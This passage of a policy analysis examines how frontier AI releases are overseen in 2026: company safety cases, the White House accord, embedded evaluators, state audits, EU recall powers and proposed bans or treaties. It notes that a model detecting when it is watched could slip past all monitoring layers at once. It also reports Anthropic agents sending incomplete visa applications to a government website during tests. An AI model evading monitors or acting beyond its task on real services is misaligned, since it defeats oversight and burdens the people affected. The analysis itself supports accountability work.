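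The technical argument is difficult too, because layers of protection can share a blind spot, just as two signers can. OpenAI's November account describes four layers, so that if one fails the others can limit the harm. If each layer missed 10 per cent of dangerous actions and the misses were unrelated, all four together would miss one in 10,000. But if 1 per cent of dangerous actions got past every layer for the same reason, for instance because the model had learned to detect when it was being watched, the four would miss about one in 100. A safety case has to rule out such a shared weakness, which is much harder than testing the layers one at a time. OpenAI concedes that each new level of capability makes this kind of rigour more difficult than in older industries.

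Within two months the company was describing safety cases as part of its actual process. The November post divides a model's life into research, internal use and external release, and requires a safety review before each move to the next stage. During training, models have no live internet access. IT之家 reports that a "Control Room" can stop further output from research work within 35 seconds of an order. These measures improve on a single decision before release, but the power to stop work quickly only helps if the person in charge of it is willing to use it during an important run.

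### The proposals of late 2026

OpenAI would like the same requirement to apply to its competitors. Around 1 December, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, proposed requiring developers to prove they have sufficient safeguards before a model passes each of a series of capability thresholds. They also suggested limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, which could rise as safety methods improve. РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* reports the company's position that giving up superintelligence would be better than risking losing control of the future.

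The proposal is a sensible reply to Anthropic's point about competitors, because a shared gate would not put the most careful company at a disadvantage. OpenAI cited its September pause as a decision that hurt its competitive position and that it made without knowing whether other companies were meeting comparable standards. But InfoCom notes that the text does not say who would enforce the thresholds.

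The choice of measure is also doubtful. OpenAI wants to base the thresholds largely on perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, combined with other tests. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, admits that scores are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect gains from methods such as step-by-step reasoning. A developer could use such methods to make a model considerably more capable while staying below the threshold. The better part of the plan is that a model would pass the first threshold only if people could still monitor what it does.

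Outside pressure kept increasing that autumn. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The same month, OpenAI agreed to let four outside organisations study its models. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi objects that none of them will check whether the company follows its own safety commitments.

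### Refusals and exceptions that stay private

OpenAI promises to publish test results, its reasons for a major release and, for models above the High threshold, information on safeguards. It does not promise to publish the advisory group's recommendation. Employees can ask for a summary of the recommendation and find out whether the leadership overruled its advisers, but the public cannot. The framework also does not require the company to publish how many models it decided were not covered.

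A single refusal to release a model is very hard to interpret when the public sees only the models that were shelved. Suppose that in one year the advisory group opposed ten releases, and the leadership went ahead with nine and shelved one. In another year the group opposed one release, and the leadership shelved it. The public sees one shelved model in both years and can't tell how often the leadership overrode the group. A company also has more reason to announce that it held a model back for safety than that it ignored a warning.

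A company could resolve much of this, without revealing anything dangerous, by publishing annual counts of how many models the group reviewed, how often it advised against release, how often the leadership or the board disagreed, and how many models skipped the review. HHS already publishes a list of its pathogen panel's decisions.

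## Outside approval of advanced AI: audits, laws and treaty proposals

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each make the final decision on whether to release their own models. Governments, evaluators and campaigners have set up or proposed outside checks on that decision. These checks differ in whether an outsider can stop a release and in who can override a refusal.

Under an approval gate, a developer needs an outside body's approval before release, so a slow or silent regulator stops the release. An authority that can only intervene afterwards may order a model off the market, but the model stays available until it does. An auditor examines the company's work and reports on it, and somebody else decides how to respond. A disclosure duty only requires the developer to publish certain facts or report them to the government.

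| Arrangement in December 2026 | Kind | Can an outsider stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Voluntary audit | No |
| Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI | Voluntary audit | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Compulsory annual audit from 2028 | No |
| California's 2026 auditor laws | Checks on the auditors | No |
| European Commission's powers | Intervention afterwards | Yes, but the developer need not ask first |

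### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists the accord's four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor, and an independent board committee that receives the reports.

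The accord is voluntary, and its auditor has no power to stop anything. According to the Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the auditor's task is to assess whether the controls "are operating as intended". The company decides what the controls are intended to do, so if it designed its monitoring to catch half of all dangerous actions and the monitoring did so, the auditor could truthfully give it a good report.

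The board committee comes closer to having the power to block, because it must ensure that the company fixes any problems the auditors find. It could presumably insist on a delay. But it consists of the company's own directors, and the accord gives nobody outside the company a way to overrule them.

The companies also choose their auditors. The accord sets up no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, raises the fair question of who audits the AI auditors, though she runs a firm that sells such assessments and so has an interest in stricter requirements for its competitors.

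On 3 December the White House announced dates for some of this. Each company is to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). A company may therefore hire its auditor a month before its standards are in place. The companies also "will aim to" have their board committees meet by the end of January.

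The administration had earlier tried something closer to a review before release, when Trump ordered a voluntary system in June for the government to examine frontier models. In early August officials met the leading companies at the White House to clarify how the rules would work, but they kept the rules private, and smaller developers objected (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). Secrecy may protect sensitive test methods, but it also keeps outsiders from seeing whether officials made an exception for anyone.

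A federal task force may recommend compulsory reporting of AI incidents. Its head, Jay Clayton, wants the public to see the government as "the cop on the beat", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). His examples included 20 incomplete visa applications that Anthropic's agents sent to the State Department's website during tests. Reporting would help officials respond to similar cases, but only after the agents had acted. The task force's recommendations are due around 1 February 2027.

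### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei and Altman both promised in September 2026 to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with roughly the access of an employee. Anthropic began doing this with METR in October. Anthropic explains why in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), saying that it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. An outsider who sees the private evidence can publish conclusions about it.

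OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study the behaviour or inner workings of AI models. The terms differ considerably between evaluators.

| Evaluator | What it can examine | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | About what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Its findings, with narrow redactions that it can publicly question |
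| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, test results and records of flagged behaviour, over four months | Two reports, with limits on what it learns from employees |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The company's alignment tests, over six weeks | Its findings, but no results on models used only inside OpenAI |

METR's position at Anthropic looks strong. Six of its staff have company hardware and office space, and Anthropic cannot veto their findings, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. But Anthropic is creating three levels of access, and only METR has the highest. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the company's work on chemical and biological weapons, has the lowest and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

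At OpenAI, Apollo Research cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Apollo can also explain publicly how the conditions limited its work, a right that *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes as essential. This protection is sensible because a reader who knows what Apollo could not see is less likely to mistake a narrow report for a finding that nothing is wrong.

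Critics say OpenAI has fallen short of Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complains that no evaluator can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell the company before they have any substantive conversation. This is a serious weakness because the employees with the most to report may be the least willing to let their employer know. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

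Three former OpenAI safety researchers made similar objections. According to thezvi, the company had recently dismissed them, apparently over how they shared information with outside safety collaborators. They have a grievance, but they also know how the company handles outsiders. One of them, Mikita Balesni, said he had watched auditors negotiate for small improvements in access after Altman had promised far more.

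Neither programme lets an evaluator hold up a release. An evaluator can make it embarrassing to ignore a warning, but only if the warning comes out in time. Transluce's follow-up, planned for early 2027, should be especially useful because OpenAI intends to show Transluce how test results affect release decisions. That would be the first outside look at whether OpenAI's own approvals depend on what its reviewers find.

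The companies can also choose a different evaluator next time. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially. An evaluator that meets both conditions may still want to keep its access, which gives it a reason to soften its criticism. Publishing the terms of each engagement helps, but having a regulator or industry body assign the evaluators would help more.

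### State audits and European powers

American states have mostly chosen disclosure laws, which require developers to publish safety plans and report critical incidents. Illinois's SB 315 adds safety audits starting in 2028. In October 2026, California enacted laws that create a process for validating AI auditors, which partly answers Desai's question.

These laws hold up better than the accord because a company cannot end a compulsory audit over unwelcome findings. But an annual audit is a poor check on releases. OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra on sale in September 2026 and had planned to replace it in October. At that pace, a company could release several models between audits, and the auditor would be reviewing decisions that nobody could undo.

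The European Commission has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, and tell the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can impose this fine itself, whereas the Council can still block EU fines on governments with excessive deficits. The EU's courts can review the Commission's decision.

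Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can order a developer to stop distributing a model, and the developer cannot override the order. But the developer doesn't need permission to begin training. It must notify the Commission when training passes 10^25 arithmetic operations, the level at which the act presumes a systemic risk, and it can release the model without waiting for an answer.

The Commission's power to recall a model is harder to use if it acts late. By the time it finds a serious fault, hospitals and businesses may have built the model into their work, and they will lobby against a recall. The largest automatic cuts under the US pay-as-you-go law have the same problem. If the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), a recall won't remove the copies people have already downloaded.

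Most of these arrangements are too new to show any erosion. The Commission has had its powers for four months, the evaluators at OpenAI have barely started, and the accord's first deadlines have not passed. The gap between Altman's promise and OpenAI's programme is a bad sign, but it dates from the programme's start, so it isn't evidence of how well such a check lasts.

### A regulator that can say no

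In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes political institutions as slow and calls for compulsory testing of AI models by qualified third parties. The tests would cover four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research that speeds up the other three. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, a government agency could block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk, much as the Federal Aviation Administration inspects aircraft before they fly.

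Only the agency votes under the proposal, so it matters a great deal who can replace its head. The record of the existing federal testing centre is not encouraging. Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April, his successor left after a few months, and the centre has stopped publishing its research. Officials there were recently asked to report informally to the White House, according to two former officials quoted in the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Some people think that closeness could bring the centre more attention and more money than its current $10 million a year, which is about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. But the centre would struggle to refuse if the White House wanted a model released.

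The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would also provide for independent third-party evaluation. The accord commits nobody to legislation and states only that new laws may make sense over time.

### Consensus as a threshold

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) calls for a ban on developing AI that far exceeds human abilities. The ban would last until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Both conditions must hold, so either scientists or the public could keep the ban in place.

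The *Statement* does not define "broad" or "strong", say which scientists count, or name anyone to judge whether the conditions are met. If 70 per cent of AI researchers thought development would be safe, that would satisfy a two-thirds rule but not a 90 per cent rule, and the result could change again if the count left out people who work for AI companies. The *Statement* also has no exception clause, amendment rule or right to withdraw. These gaps are forgivable in a text of about 30 words written to attract signatures, but a government that adopted it would have to settle all these points.

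The word "superintelligence" needs a definition too. On the day of the accord, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" and asked for a proposed legal definition within 60 days. If that definition covered ordinary AI, an American ban on superintelligence would either forbid far too much or be redrafted to forbid almost nothing.

### A treaty with a limit on computing

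Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers superintelligence an extinction risk, have drafted a full international agreement. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor smaller ones. Its inspectors would track AI chips and check how they were used. The limit is strict, since GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 20 times as many operations to train, according to outside estimates.

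A numerical limit leaves much less room for dispute than "broad consensus", but it goes out of date. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, after four years a run of 10^24 operations would achieve what takes 1.6 × 10^25 today. A limit that nobody could amend would therefore allow more capable systems over time. The draft also restricts research that would bring superintelligence closer, and its designers accept that new methods could make the agreement less effective. It would make sense to let a small majority of members lower the limit but require a large majority to raise it.

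The agreement would last until superintelligence can be developed safely, and somebody would have to judge when that is. Whatever the formal voting rule, either the United States or China could end the agreement by leaving, because the other would then have little reason to stay. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb three years later. A long notice period would help the remaining members only if inspectors could keep working during it.

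An obvious objection to requiring approval from many parties is that they may deadlock. Suppose 20 governments must approve a project that is safe, and each independently has a 95 per cent chance of recognising this. Under unanimity the project passes only 36 per cent of the time. If 15 votes are enough, it passes more than 99.9 per cent of the time. In practice governments would not judge independently, since rivals might vote no to hold each other back. Supporters of a ban can answer that deadlock leaves the ban in force, which is the result they want while the danger remains, but this will persuade only people who think the danger is large.

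Delay does harm even if the vote eventually reaches the right decision. The draft would leave existing safe uses of AI alone, but its designers concede that it would give up beneficial capabilities and impose costs on industry and financial markets. They also concede that it opens some paths to authoritarian control, but argue that the present course carries more of that risk. Capture by a few powerful members could be hard to detect in a body that decides who may train which AI systems, particularly if it keeps its evidence secret for security reasons.

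The hardest objection is that countries that stay out could train larger models while members held back. The draft's designers accept that the United States would lose its technological lead, but argue that racing towards superintelligence is more dangerous than any of these drawbacks. Chip tracking makes their argument more credible, because a non-member would have trouble building a large cluster if the countries that make advanced chips refused to sell to it. The draft would be much less effective against a country that could make its own chips.

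Companies that tried to agree on a pause among themselves would also face a legal problem. The accord's signatories plan to meet regularly to set safety standards, and Crowell & Moring warn that this may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued AI developers over alleged coordination to slow development.
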